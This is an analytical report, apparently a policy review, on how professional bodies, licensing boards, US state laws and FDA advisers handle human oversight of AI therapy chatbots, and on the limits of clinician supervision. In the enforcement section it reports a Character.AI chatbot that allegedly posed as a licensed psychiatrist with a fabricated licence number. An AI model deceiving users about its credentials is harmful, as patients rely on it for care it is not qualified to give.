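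The revision has taken longer than the association expected. The 90-day comment period closed on 19 March 2025, according to the International Association of Applied Psychology's *Global Developments in Ethics Relevant to Psychology*. The Society of Addiction Psychology (2025) reported that 66 groups had commented, that the task force expected to finish its review by early 2026, and that a new draft for comment would probably follow. Task force members were still due to discuss the "current draft" at the association's convention in August 2026, according to the programme for the American Psychological Association's *Ethics Committee Presents*.

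### The psychotherapy division's report

The most detailed of these positions comes from the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, Division 29 of the American Psychological Association. Joshua Swift, the society's 2026 president, set up a ten-member work group chaired by Stewart Cooper, which published its report in September 2026. Cooper and colleagues state that the report is neither association policy nor a practice guideline, so psychologists are not required to follow it.

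The report sets out six principles:

1. AI augments humans and does not replace them.
2. Humans remain accountable. The qualified professional has final responsibility for a decision, whatever informed it.
3. Psychologists evaluate AI output critically, because fluent text can be wrong and a reviewer can't spot an omission that she wouldn't have thought of herself.
4. Use of AI is ethical and safe, which means settling privacy, consent, transparency and fairness beforehand and giving patients a real chance to decline.
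5. Human relationships remain central, and nobody can delegate them.
6. Learning and governance continue. Clinics can write a policy on AI and check their agreements with vendors now, without waiting for definitive standards.

Cooper and colleagues want psychologists to ask three questions before adopting a tool, because it is much easier to decline a tool than to remove one that a clinic has come to rely on. Does it enhance or erode the human relationships that the work depends on? Does it preserve the psychologist's accountability? Does it respect the patient's "narrative integrity" and cultural context? Narrative integrity presumably means that software should not replace patients' own accounts of their lives with categories.

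AI note-taking is usually considered low-risk, and it may improve the therapeutic relationship by letting the therapist look at the patient instead of a keyboard. But Cooper and colleagues warn that clinicians absorb the account in their AI-drafted notes when they reread them. If the software records mostly symptoms, the therapist may gradually come to see the patient mostly as a set of symptoms. An AI scribe could therefore do well on the questions about relationships and accountability but still fail the one about narrative integrity, even if every sentence in its notes was accurate.

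The report recommends that psychologists reason independently, whenever feasible, before they consult an AI model, verify what the model produces, protect confidentiality when they handle data, and review AI-assisted documentation before it enters a patient's record.

Reasoning first is the least familiar of these, and probably the most useful. A psychologist who has already judged a patient's risk of suicide can treat the model's answer as a second opinion. If she asks the model first, her own analysis becomes a revision of its answer. Cooper and colleagues say she has then delegated the judgement, regardless of what she writes in the notes. They don't think awareness of the problem is enough, and cite a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy still accepted some of a model's errors. The same reasoning counts against review screens that open with a finished draft, including the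 one in Google's g-AMIE system, where physicians edited a message the software had written.

All four practices suit assistive AI, where the output goes to the psychologist, but they don't cover how to supervise a chatbot whose reply the patient has already read. Cooper and colleagues address this briefly in the report's section on clinical practice. They accept AI tools that coach patients in skills between sessions, guide them through cognitive reframing or help them with exposure exercises, in which patients gradually face what they fear. They say a psychologist or other mental health professional should prescribe and monitor these uses. Since reframing a distressing thought is therapeutic work, they are in effect accepting a chatbot that is autonomous in conversation, as long as a clinician keeps authority over it. They don't say how often the clinician should check it, though they acknowledge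 that oversight adds to clinicians' workload.

Another passage in the report, under the principle of accountability, is harder to reconcile with that acceptance. It says that a system which determines risk without a human in the loop is not functioning as a clinical tool. Read literally, this would exclude software that detects suicidal thoughts and pauses a chat before any therapist has seen it. The passage may mean only that a person must make the final determination. But at two in the morning the software's determination is the only one available, and switching the software off until a clinician wakes up would make the patient less safe.

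### Does therapy need a human in principle?

Most associations defend the clinician's role by pointing to what AI gets wrong. Cooper and colleagues go further and argue that AI should not replace therapists even if the technology matures, because the work depends on capacities that are part of being human. They say that even a model that knew everything the patient had ever told a therapist would have "nothing at stake in what happens next".

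Set out as an argument, the claim runs roughly as follows:

1. Psychotherapy succeeds through the relationship between patient and therapist.
2. That relationship requires a therapist who is capable of empathy and attachment and has something at stake in what happens to the patient.
3. These capacities come from evolution and from a life spent in actual relationships. A language model has only approximations of them from its training data, and a better model would still have only approximations.
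4. Therefore no AI system can do the work of psychotherapy in a human's place, however capable it becomes.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but the premises about how therapy succeeds are at least partly empirical, so outcomes could count against them. Suppose a large trial randomly assigned people with depression to a human therapist or to a chatbot without clinician supervision. If the chatbot's patients recovered as often, stayed well as long and came to no more harm, it would be hard to argue that treatment succeeds only through a relationship with someone who has something at stake. A defender could reply that the patients had formed a relationship with the chatbot, but would then have to give up the claim that the relationship must be with a human.

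Researchers could also test which aspect of the therapist's stake helps patients. Patients may benefit from the therapist's actual concern, which leads her to think about a case on the way home and to phone when someone misses an appointment. Or they may benefit mainly from believing that someone is concerned. A trial could give patients similar replies and vary what they were told about who wrote them, although deceiving people in treatment would raise ethical problems. If the benefit came mainly from belief, the argument would support honesty about who is replying more strongly than a claim about what software can never do.

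The report relies on evidence of this kind. Cooper and colleagues cite decades of research on the therapeutic alliance and studies in which human guidance made digital programs more effective. They also draw on an encyclical on AI by Pope Leo XIV, which they treat as philosophy rather than religious authority, and say that it and the empirical literature independently support the same conclusion. Different evidence could therefore weaken that conclusion. Cooper and colleagues mention that some users have rated their alliance with an AI program as comparable to one with a therapist, but they fairly object that these studies covered few kinds of patient and had no comparison group treated by licensed therapists. A study that fixed both problems could still find the alliances comparable, or it could find that they are not.

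Several of the report's other reasons do depend on the technology's immaturity. According to the report, AI systems lack a robust "theory of mind" (the ability to attribute beliefs and feelings to other people), miss tone of voice and body language, handle crises badly and have mostly been tested only in pilot studies. These are good reasons for caution now, but any of them could change, so they can't support a claim that is meant to hold however good the technology gets.

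If only an encounter between two people counts as psychotherapy by definition, no trial could refute the claim. But the claim would then no longer tell a health service whether to offer the software, which could be just as effective even if it isn't called psychotherapy.

The report's appeal to dignity is more substantial. Cooper and colleagues hold that reducing a patient to a classification diminishes the person even when the classification is accurate. This is a moral claim, so better scores on a depression questionnaire would not refute it. Some patients want another person to understand what has happened to them, even if this doesn't cure them, and a service that offered them only software would deny them something important. That is a strong reason to give every patient access to a human therapist, but a weaker reason to withhold an effective program from someone who prefers it or faces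 a year on a waiting list.

Accountability is another reason for human involvement, and it would remain even if chatbots improved. When treatment goes wrong, the patient needs someone who can explain the decision, put it right and bear the consequences, and software can't do any of this in the way a licensed professional can. This argument supports the supervising-clinician model more directly than the argument about relationships does, because a clinician who reads transcripts may hardly know the patient. But it doesn't show that the accountable person must be a therapist. A medical director might be accountable for a chatbot without meeting its users, provided the director had the authority and time to change what it did.

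The teams behind the report's four main sections worked independently and reached compatible conclusions, and the report presents this agreement as a finding. But the team members all belonged to a work group of one psychotherapy society, and therapists have a stake in the view that nothing can replace them. Agreement from patients or computer scientists would have been more persuasive. The team that wrote the section on research disclosed that it had used one AI tool to help find literature and ChatGPT to polish the language, and that it had reviewed the results itself, which is roughly what the report recommends.

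### Psychologists' bodies elsewhere, and the licensing boards

The practice guidelines of the Australian Psychological Society are closer to ordinary professional rules than Division 29's report. Under the guidelines, AI must not replace professional decision-making, clinical judgement or formulation (the psychologist's account of how a patient's problems arose and what keeps them going). Psychologists are fully responsible for their entire service, including anything the technology produces.

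That wording makes no exception for output the psychologist never saw. If she assigned a chatbot to a patient as part of her service, she would apparently be responsible for its every reply. Some psychologists would respond by reading more transcripts. Others would stop recommending chatbots, and their patients might then choose one themselves and not mention it. The society's authority is also limited, because its code of ethics governs only its members. A separate code from the Psychology Board of Australia has applied to all psychologists in the country since 1 December 2025, according to the International Association of Applied Psychology.

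*The Top 10 Principles for Understanding Artificial Intelligence in Psychology* (2026), from the Global Psychology Alliance, is an introductory text for psychologists in many countries on integrating AI into mental health services. It covers human oversight as well as ethics, bias, professional competence and fair access to care. The alliance doesn't license or discipline anyone, so the principles would become binding only if a national body adopted them.

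The British Psychological Society's president, Laura Dean, said in 2026 that AI "cannot replace the vital human element in mental health care". Her warning was about unregulated, open-access chatbots, according to Clarke's *Psychologists issue warning over AI chatbots giving ‘harmful’ mental health advice*. Dean also called for research, involving practitioners and people who use AI for support, into how and where human-led services can safely incorporate it. This position is more open than Division 29's because it treats the proper place of AI as unsettled.

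The Association of State and Provincial Psychology Boards (ASPPB) represents the bodies that license psychologists in the United States and Canada. ASPPB's *Exploring the Balance Between Innovation, Responsibility, and Human Judgment* assumes that AI will enter practice and discusses how psychologists should use it and who is responsible when they do. ASPPB's *AI in Psychological Practice* lists steps regulators could take, as suggested by Ernest Wayde, a member of the panel behind the American psychologists' health advisory. Boards could state plainly that the licensed professional remains responsible for the use of AI. They could also define how much practitioners and board members need to know about AI, and issue guidance on when and how to record its use in a patient's file.

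These are a speaker's suggestions, not rules, but boards have the power to act on them. The one about records may matter most for supervised chatbots. A board that receives a complaint will want to know whether and when the psychologist read the conversation, and what she did next. Without a record, the board could hardly tell a psychologist who supervised carefully from one who never opened a transcript.

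The American Board of Professional Psychology (ABPP), which certifies specialists, has given them similar advice. *Ethical Considerations in the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Psychological Practice*, an ABPP column from July 2024, says that the psychologist must be "the conscious oversight" who controls and adjusts what the software generates so that it does no harm. The column is about the psychologist's own work products, such as reports, which she can correct before anyone else reads them.

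### Counsellors, family therapists and social workers

The American Counseling Association has chosen to leave most of the detail about AI out of its new code of ethics. *Understanding the Upcoming Changes to the ACA Code of Ethics*, published by the National Board for Certified Counselors, quotes an official named Linde, who says separate guidelines will cover AI and other fast-changing subjects. The association planned to take public comments on the draft code from March to mid-April 2026. The final version was due that autumn, according to the association's *ACA Code of Ethics*.

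The psychologists' draft takes the opposite course by building technology into the code. Both approaches have drawbacks. The psychologists have spent well over a year and a half revising their draft since comments closed, and chatbots have changed a good deal in that time. Counsellors could update a guideline in a few weeks, but it may not be enforceable. A counsellor who ignored it would break the code only if the code contained a general duty covering the same conduct.

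The American Association for Marriage and Family Therapy (AAMFT) has had a revised code of ethics since 1 January 2026, and its ethics committee enforces it. A general duty in an enforced code can bind a therapist more firmly than a detailed recommendation about AI in a report that disclaims official status.

The National Association of Social Workers added provisions on technology to its Code of Ethics in 2017. The provisions require social workers to discuss their policies on technology with clients and obtain informed consent before providing services through it. These duties would apply to a social worker who assigned a chatbot, but a good conversation at the outset would satisfy them, whatever happened afterwards. The association's Illinois chapter went further and supported the state's 2025 law against AI therapy.

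### Who requires what

The table includes the medical and psychiatric associations for comparison. "Asks for" covers everything from official policy to advice in an article, because few of these requirements are binding.

| Requirement | Who asks for it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| AI does not replace the clinician | American Psychological Association; Cooper and colleagues; Australian Psychological Society; AMA; American Psychiatric Association | Whether a closely supervised chatbot counts as a replacement |
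| A clinician is responsible for the use of AI | Cooper and colleagues; Australian Psychological Society; ASPPB (a speaker's suggestion); American Psychiatric Association (article for members) | Whether this includes replies the clinician never saw |
| The clinician checks output before using it | Cooper and colleagues; ABPP; American Psychiatric Association (article for members) | What to do about replies that go straight to the patient |
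| The clinician reasons before consulting the software | Cooper and colleagues | When this is not "feasible" |
| A clinician prescribes and monitors tools that patients use between sessions | Cooper and colleagues | How often, and how many conversations |
| Clinicians ask patients about their own chatbot use | American Psychological Association; Cooper and colleagues | How to learn about use that patients conceal |
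| People audit a sample of conversations | American Psychological Association, of developers | The size of the sample and the auditors' qualifications |
| The treating physician directs autonomous tools | AMA | What "direction" means, and what happens if a psychologist provides the treatment |
| The amount of oversight depends on evidence and risk | AMA (voluntary framework) | Providers decide for themselves |
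| A minimum share of conversations for a clinician to read | No body | Anything from none to all of them |
| A deadline for responding to an alert | No body | Whether a service needs staff at night |
| A minimum accuracy for software that detects risk | No body; the AMA asks only for reliable detection | How many missed cases are acceptable |
| A maximum number of chatbot users per supervising clinician | No body | Whether one clinician could supervise thousands |

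## Who is responsible: professional duty, liability and licensing law

Most professional bodies hold clinicians responsible for the AI they use, but "responsible" can mean three things. A person may have the authority to decide what the software does, a professional duty to use it with care, or liability, which means a court can make them pay for harm.

When a clinic buys a chatbot for patients to use between sessions, responsibilities often fall to different people. The clinic's owner decides which patients get the chatbot and whether anyone has paid time to read the transcripts. The developer decides how it replies. Each therapist owes a duty to her own patients, and her licensing board can discipline her for ignoring an alert even if the patient came to no harm. Liability usually requires an injury. In the United States, a patient who sues for malpractice must show that the clinician owed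 a duty, fell below the accepted standard of care and caused harm by doing so. The clinic may have to pay for its employee's negligence, and the patient may also try to sue the developer for selling a defective product.

The FDA's advisers have not settled who should bear which responsibility. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) reports that Dr Clarkson, a participant in the November 2025 meeting on generative AI devices for mental health, said accountability remained poorly defined. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth, whose team built the therapy chatbot Therabot, replied that developers should bear the main responsibility when a tool directly causes harm. Andrew Trister of Verily, a health technology company, said that in current practice those who deploy the software typically carry the liability instead, because technology companies have nothing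 like clinicians' malpractice arrangements.

Alex Siegel, a lawyer and psychologist at ASPPB, similarly warns that practitioners may be held responsible for their use of AI even when another company supplies the platform. He says that some jurisdictions make the professional ultimately responsible and hold the platform harmless. The professional then bears the duty and liability for software that the company mostly controls.

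### Supervising a chatbot like a trainee

Psychologists often explain their duties by comparing AI to a junior colleague. In the same ASPPB article, Gabriel Cline, a member of Missouri's licensing committee for psychologists, compares it to a capable intern whose work the psychologist must review before it becomes part of professional practice. Ian Nicholson, a Canadian psychologist, compares it to a junior staff member. Cline also describes a system that repeatedly produced incorrect test results, which he might have accepted if he had known less about the subject.

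Comparing AI to a supervised trainee works well for tasks such as summarising records and drafting reports, because the psychologist sees the work before it is used. The comparison is less convincing for a chatbot that talks to patients. Many trainees can lose a registration or limited licence, and they owe the patient duties of their own, in addition to their supervisor's. A supervisor can also ask a trainee why she changed the subject when a patient mentioned his father, and her answer may reveal a misunderstanding that would affect other cases. A chatbot will also produce an explanation, but it is newly generated text and may not describe how the software arrived at its earlier reply.

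Supervisors have reason to trust trainees more over time because trainees learn from correction. With a chatbot, a software update can suddenly remove the grounds for trust. A therapist who has read two hundred good transcripts has evidence about the version that produced them, but the developer may replace that version without telling her.

The number of patients also affects what a supervisor can see. A supervisor can know about every patient a trainee treats. If a chatbot repeats a mistake in thousands of conversations, each therapist sees only what happened to her own patients. Someone with access to conversations across many clinics, usually the developer, can much more easily recognise that the mistakes have a single cause. But the chatbot is easier to supervise in one respect, because its transcripts are complete, whereas a trainee's notes leave out whatever she failed to notice.

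Some proposals would give software a status closer to a trainee's. Patricia Areán, a former division director at the National Institute of Mental Health, suggested to the FDA's advisers that they use clinician credentialing as a model. Reviewers would assess development teams, read transcripts or simulated sessions, and keep checking quality after release. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026), a law firm's review of new legislation, describes bills in Idaho and Iowa that would have created a Board of Autonomous Medical Practice to license AI providers, starting with a two-year provisional licence under state supervision. Both legislatures adjourned for the year without passing the bills. A provisional licence resembles a training period, but a company that lost one would lose revenue rather than a career, which a trainee could lose.

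### The case for a licensed person, and the risk of a scapegoat

Lloyd (2026), in *As AI Moves Into Therapy, Social Workers are Racing to Set Limits*, points out that no licensing board or supervisor can hold a chatbot to account, and that it has no code of ethics to follow and no duty to protect anyone. (In many states, the duty to protect requires a therapist to act when a patient threatens serious violence against someone else.) On this view, a licensed person must be responsible for the software, because rules work only on someone who can follow them and has something to lose. A company may treat a fine as a business expense, but a therapist could lose her licence and her living, which gives her a reason to be careful before anyone gets hurt.

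A licence does not give a clinician the means to supervise an AI system well. An operator without those means may become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who coined the term, calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, Elish argued, the nearest human may absorb the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the system and its makers.

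Suppose a therapist has 40 patients who each talk to a chatbot three times a week. Reading all 120 transcripts at five minutes each would take her ten hours a week, but her employer allows her one hour, enough for 12 transcripts. If a patient comes to harm after a conversation she didn't open, the developer can truthfully say that a licensed clinician was supervising, and the clinic that she had access to the transcript, even though she didn't have time to read most of them.

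The same problem came up at the FDA's meeting, where Dr Liran asked how to stop companies from meeting a human-in-the-loop requirement with too few staff. Chase Chick is chief executive of Gray Sky AI, whose app brings in a licensed counsellor when conversations suggest abuse or danger. He replied that regulations must require enough licensed professionals for the number of users. He also wanted licence holders to be accountable when they can't meet their responsibilities. A staffing rule would address Elish's problem, but penalising licence holders who can't keep up could recreate it unless they have the power to turn new users away.

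State legislators have also proposed changes to AI liability. Manatt Health counts about 20 such bills in 2026, none of which had passed by its July review. One would stop developers and deployers from avoiding liability by arguing that a clinician's failure to override the software broke the chain of causation. Another would extend malpractice to clinicians who rely on AI negligently or excessively. The two bills are compatible, since a therapist who never opens a transcript and a developer whose chatbot gives dangerous advice can both be at fault.

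Elish's objection is therefore strongest when supervision exists only on paper. It is weaker if the therapist has paid time to read transcripts and can switch the chatbot off. But removing the therapist's liability altogether would give her less reason to read the transcripts.

### The Illinois act, clause by clause

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which took effect on 1 August 2025, separates permitted from prohibited uses of AI mainly by task. It is meant to protect people seeking therapy from unqualified providers, including "unregulated artificial intelligence systems". Several other states have since borrowed from it.

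Licensed professionals may use AI for administrative and supplementary support. Administrative support covers scheduling, reminders, billing, insurance claims and messages about logistics that contain no therapeutic advice. Supplementary support includes keeping client records and therapy notes, finding outside resources or referrals, and analysing anonymised data to follow clients' progress, subject to the professional's review. In both cases the professional must keep "full responsibility for all interactions, outputs, and data use". The legislature did not specify whether this means professional duty, liability or both. The responsibility includes the vendor's handling of data, over which a therapist may have very little control.

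Under the consent rule, a professional who uses AI for supplementary support and records or transcribes the therapy session must tell the patient in writing that she will use AI and for what specific purpose, and the patient must agree in writing. Accepting general terms of use that mention AI among other things does not count as consent, and the patient can withdraw consent at any time after giving it. A therapist who types rough notes from memory and has AI tidy them would not need consent under this clause, though privacy law would still apply.

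Nobody may provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public in Illinois, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. A licensed professional may not let AI:

1. make independent therapeutic decisions;
2. communicate therapeutically with clients itself, in any form;
3. produce treatment plans or recommendations for therapy unless she reviews and approves them; or
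4. detect emotions or mental states.

The act defines therapeutic communication broadly, as any interaction in a clinical or professional setting meant to diagnose, treat or address a person's mental, emotional or behavioural concerns. Its examples include reassuring someone in distress and working with a client on a treatment plan. A therapist may therefore have a language model draft a plan, but she has to approve it and discuss it with the client herself. The act sets no standard for how carefully she must review the draft.

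The ban on detecting emotions or mental states has no exception for professional review, and it may cover more than legislators intended. Software that flags suicidal thoughts in a patient's messages arguably detects a mental state, so a therapist who relied on it could break the law, even though many supervised systems depend on this safeguard.

The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can investigate suspected violations and, after a hearing, impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances. The act does not define a single violation, so fifty therapeutic messages from a chatbot to one patient might count as one violation or fifty. The penalty goes to the department. The act gives injured patients no express right to sue, so they would have to rely on other law, such as malpractice or product liability.

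The act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and publicly available self-help and educational materials that do not purport to offer therapy. It does not exempt research.

The definition of "licensed professional" excludes physicians, so the four prohibitions do not bind psychiatrists. Read literally, however, the rule that only a licensed professional may conduct therapy would bar psychiatrists from offering psychotherapy, which the legislators are very unlikely to have intended. Siegel, at ASPPB, has also noted that such rules exclude medicine.

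### Would a closely supervised chatbot be lawful in Illinois?

A psychologist, counsellor or social worker in Illinois who let a chatbot conduct therapy with her clients would almost certainly break the law, however closely she supervised it. Even if she watched every conversation live and could stop it at any moment, she would still be letting software interact directly with clients. The legislature made an exception for treatment plans that a professional reviews and approves, but none for therapeutic communication, so it is hard to argue that the law implies one for supervised chatbots.

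The act is less clear about pre-delivery review, in which software drafts each reply and the therapist edits and sends it. The therapist is arguably the one communicating with the patient. But the act allows AI only for administrative and supplementary support, neither of which may involve therapeutic communication, and a regulator could decide that drafting a therapeutic message counts as therapeutic communication. A therapist who sent the drafts without reading them would have a much weaker defence.

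A product like Grow Therapy's between-session coach could also violate the act. The company says the coach does not deliver treatment, which might support an argument that it is self-help. But the act lists therapeutic guidance and emotional support as examples of therapeutic communication, and a therapist's access to the transcripts makes the setting look more clinical. Closer supervision could therefore weaken the company's legal position. ChatGPT probably falls outside the act because no clinician supervises it and its maker does not present it as treatment.

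### Nevada, Utah and the laws of 2026

Nevada restricts clinicians more tightly. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025), in force since 1 July 2025, bars them from using AI in connection with care they provide directly to a patient. They may use it for administrative work, including organising session notes, but must independently check the accuracy of what it produces for notes and billing. The permitted uses do not include drafting treatment plans. The restrictions cover trainees and, unlike those in Illinois, psychiatrists. A clinician who breaks them commits unprofessional conduct and can face discipline from their licensing board.

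Nevada also bans companies from offering a system "specifically programmed" to provide a service that would count as professional mental health care if a person provided it. The civil penalty is up to $15,000 per violation. General-purpose chatbots should fall outside this ban because they are not specifically programmed for therapy, but the law still prohibits their developers from claiming that they can provide professional care.

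The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025) allows mental health chatbots and regulates the companies that supply them. A chatbot must disclose that it is not human before a user first gets access, again after more than seven days without use, and whenever the user asks. With limited exceptions, suppliers may not sell or share users' health information, and they may not use what people type to choose advertisements for other products. The state can fine them up to $2,500 per violation.

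Utah's law involves clinicians mainly through a legal defence. A chatbot supplier accused of unlawful or unprofessional conduct under the state's licensing law can defend itself by proving that it filed a written policy with the state, followed it and kept records of the chatbot's development. The policy must describe how licensed therapists take part in development and review, though no therapist has to supervise any particular patient's conversations. The policy must also describe how the supplier responds in real time to an acute risk of physical harm, and how it tests that the chatbot's output poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist. That comparison is hard to make because the supplier would need to know how often human therapists do harm.

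Utah's act could unintentionally exclude closely supervised chatbots. It counts software as generative AI only if it produces unscripted output "with limited or no human oversight", so these chatbots might not qualify, and their users would lose the act's disclosure and privacy protections.

Five more states restricted AI therapy chatbots in 2026, according to *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026). Colorado and Maine largely followed Illinois. Maine also requires therapists to explain how they will store and delete session data and whether anyone will use it for training. Colorado bars public and private insurers from paying for psychotherapy performed by an AI system.

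According to Manatt Health, Colorado's law bars licensed professionals from letting AI conduct therapeutic communication, even under supervision. The sponsors justified the law partly by warning that people can mistake chatbots for legitimate therapy when no licensed professional provides input or oversight (Colorado Senate Democrats, *Legislation to Establish Guardrails for AI in Healthcare Signed Into Law*). Representative Gretchen Rydin described it as prohibiting AI from "independently" providing therapy (DHInsights, 2026). These are good reasons to require supervision, but they don't explain why the law also bars supervised AI from therapeutic communication.

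Vermont is more open to supervised use. Mental health professionals there may use AI tools that comply with federal privacy law, including medical software they prescribe or recommend, as long as they review and approve any mental health services. If every chatbot reply counts as a service, the professional must read each one before the patient does, but a single approval might be enough if the service is the whole course of treatment. Vermont also allows services provided in studies approved by an ethics or privacy board.

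The table compares the six states on two uses of AI by a psychologist or other non-physician therapist.

| State | In force from | AI drafts a treatment plan that a clinician approves | Chatbot conducts therapy under a clinician's supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | 7 May 2025 | Outside the chatbot law | Not banned by the chatbot law |
| Nevada | 1 July 2025 | Not a permitted use | Barred |
| Illinois | 1 August 2025 | Allowed | Barred |
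| Vermont | 17 June 2026 | Allowed | Apparently allowed if the clinician prescribes or recommends it and approves the services |
| Maine | 29 July 2026 | Allowed | Barred |
| Colorado | 12 August 2026 | Allowed | Barred |

Rhode Island bars licensed providers from using AI to make independent therapeutic decisions or treatment plans. Becker's Behavioral Health gives 1 January 2027 as the effective date, while Manatt Health gives 22 June 2026 for the state's rules on therapists' use of AI.

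Other states regulate mainly what companies claim about their chatbots. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* reports that Tennessee and Idaho prohibit chatbots from representing themselves as qualified mental health professionals. Nebraska's law is similar, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. A chatbot could comply with such a law and still provide something very like therapy.

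Texas has set a more precise standard of review, but only for behaviour analysts. They must personally check all treatment materials that AI produces or helps to produce, and document the check in the client's file. A board investigating a complaint would then have a record of what the clinician did.

California nearly adopted the Illinois approach. Senate Bill 903 would have limited licensed professionals to administrative and supplementary uses of AI, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *California AI therapy bot ban heads to governor’s desk*. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) lists the state's associations of psychologists and of marriage and family therapists among the sponsors, and gives the board's position as "support if amended". The bill passed with one vote against it in the Assembly and none in the Senate, but the governor vetoed it on 30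 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026).

### Enforcement so far

In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, under the state's Medical Practice Act, not a special law on AI therapy. Manatt Health reports that one of the company's chatbots allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a fabricated Pennsylvania licence number. The state argues that the company itself practised medicine without a licence. Because it is seeking an injunction, it does not have to prove first that a patient was hurt. No court had ruled by the time of Manatt Health's July review. If Pennsylvania wins, other states could try using their existing licensing laws against developers.

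Manatt Health mentions no penalties under the Illinois, Nevada or Utah statutes, though its review concentrates on new legislation and may have missed some.

Utah officials have disagreed about whether human review makes an AI system acceptable. On 20 April 2026 the state's Medical Licensing Board called for the immediate suspension of a pilot in which Doctronic's software renews prescriptions. The board objected that nobody had consulted it and that overseeing refills is a task for licensed practitioners. State officials refused the next day, pointing out that in the pilot's first phase a licensed physician reviews every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy.

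### What the FDA's advisers said about human oversight

State licensing laws govern who may practise, while the FDA decides whether companies may market software as a medical device. At the November 2025 meeting, Michelle Tarver, who directs the agency's device centre, said the FDA had not yet authorised any generative AI device for a mental health condition. It had authorised other software to help diagnose autism and assess attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

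The FDA's advisers wanted a clinician to evaluate the patient comprehensively before prescribing a hypothetical chatbot for depression, because substance use or a metabolic condition can also cause psychiatric symptoms. They wanted the patient and clinician to have a plan in case symptoms get worse, and the prescriber to have access to information about how the patient uses the chatbot. According to the FDA's minutes, the advisers also favoured testing such devices in stages, beginning with clinician oversight.

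The FDA's advisers regarded over-the-counter chatbots as significantly riskier than prescribed ones. According to the FDA's shorter summary of the meeting, they suggested that trials may need to show that an autonomous device performs as well as one with human involvement. Supervised care would then be the standard for judging unsupervised care, although a poorly supervised chatbot would be an easy standard to meet. Diagnosis requires ruling out other conditions, judging severity and detecting suicidal thoughts, and the advisers thought that current AI systems cannot reliably do this alone. For patients aged 21 and under, they wanted continuous clinician oversight even of a prescribed chatbot.

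The minutes do not specify how many conversations a clinician should read or how quickly she should answer an alert. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen warned that a company might use the FDA's authorisation of an autonomous device to defend itself against patients who seek compensation.

The committee only advises the FDA, and its recommendations do not bind companies or clinicians. In June 2026, the FDA's web page for the committee showed no later meeting. In July, Manatt Health still listed further FDA guidance on AI among the developments to watch.

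In late June 2026, the company UpDoc announced that the FDA had cleared its software, which talks to patients between appointments and adjusts their medication doses within limits set by a clinician. Manatt Health describes this as the first clearance for a product with a patient-facing large language model. If so, the FDA had cleared no generative therapy chatbot before then. UpDoc's form of supervision would be hard to copy in therapy, because a clinician can set a maximum dose in advance but can't list every acceptable reply to a patient who says that life feels pointless.

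### If there are too few clinicians to supervise

A rule that requires a clinician may deny help to people who can't find one. The law firm Reed Smith links California's severe shortage of mental health providers to the growing use of AI for therapy. Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, argues in its commentary *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* that Nevada may be denying its residents a new form of safe and effective treatment.

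Such rules are meant to protect people, but they could also push them towards products with less clinical oversight. In Illinois or Nevada, someone who can't find a therapist and can't legally get a therapy chatbot that a clinician monitors can still use ChatGPT.

Supervision also costs money. At the FDA's meeting, Caroline Pearson of the Peterson Health Technology Institute, which evaluates digital health products, reported that self-guided tools for depression and anxiety generally produced net savings, while programs that combined software with human care increased overall spending. Medicare's ACCESS model, a voluntary payment scheme for chronic conditions that includes a behavioural health track, pays $180 to $360 per patient per year. If clinicians' time cost $100 an hour, the payment would cover about two to four hours a year. Manatt Health expects participants to rely heavily on AI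 and automation.

Researchers could estimate how many people these laws push towards general-purpose chatbots by comparing the use of such chatbots for mental health in Illinois and neighbouring states before and after August 2025. Many people would have used them anyway, since they are cheap or free and always available.

Defenders of the laws can also reply that access helps only if the treatment works. Reason's argument depends on the product being safe and effective, which the FDA's advisers wanted companies to demonstrate. The advisers accepted that chatbots could help patients in rural and under-resourced areas, but they worried about a two-tier system in which underserved patients get software while others get human care. But patients with no prospect of seeing a therapist may otherwise get no care.

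States can also make general-purpose chatbots safer without loosening the rules for therapy. Manatt Health reports that seven states enacted eight chatbot laws in the first half of 2026. Six of the laws require operators to detect signs of self-harm, suicidal thoughts or other crises and respond appropriately, for example by referring users to a crisis line. These requirements give people without a therapist some protection, but they don't provide treatment.

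The access objection is stronger against the bans in Illinois and Nevada than against supervision itself. A state could let professionals prescribe therapy software, as Vermont does, or offer companies a legal defence that depends partly on involving therapists in development and review, as Utah does. One clinician could then reach many more patients than in person. She might also be responsible for far more conversations than she could read, so the state would need to decide how many patients she may supervise and what the developer is responsible for.

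## How well clinicians detect errors in AI output

The number of patients one clinician can safely supervise depends on how reliably she notices a chatbot's mistakes and how quickly she acts on them. If a chatbot advises a patient on Monday to stop taking his antidepressant and the clinician doesn't read the transcript until Friday, she may notice the error too late to keep him from following the advice.

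### A formula for the remaining risk

Both conditions fit into a simple formula:

harmful replies that take effect = harmful replies produced × (1 − chance of noticing × chance of acting in time)

To stop a harmful reply, a clinician must notice it and then act in time. Suppose a chatbot produces 50 harmful replies in a month. If she notices 60% of them and acts in time on half of those, she stops 15, and the other 35 take effect. If she reviews replies before they are delivered, she stops all 30 that she notices, and the other 20 take effect.

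If a therapist doesn't read every conversation, her chance of noticing a harmful reply is the chance that she opens the conversation multiplied by the chance that she recognises the problem when she reads it. In a hypothetical case, a therapist who has time to read one transcript in ten and recognises 60% of the harmful replies she reads would notice only 6% of all harmful replies.

| Arrangement | Harmful replies produced | Chance of noticing | Chance of acting in time | Harmful replies that take effect |
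|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician reads everything, often too late | 50 | 60% | 50% | 35 |
| Pre-delivery review | 50 | 60% | 100% | 20 |
| Clinician reads one transcript in ten | 50 | 6% | 50% | 48.5 |
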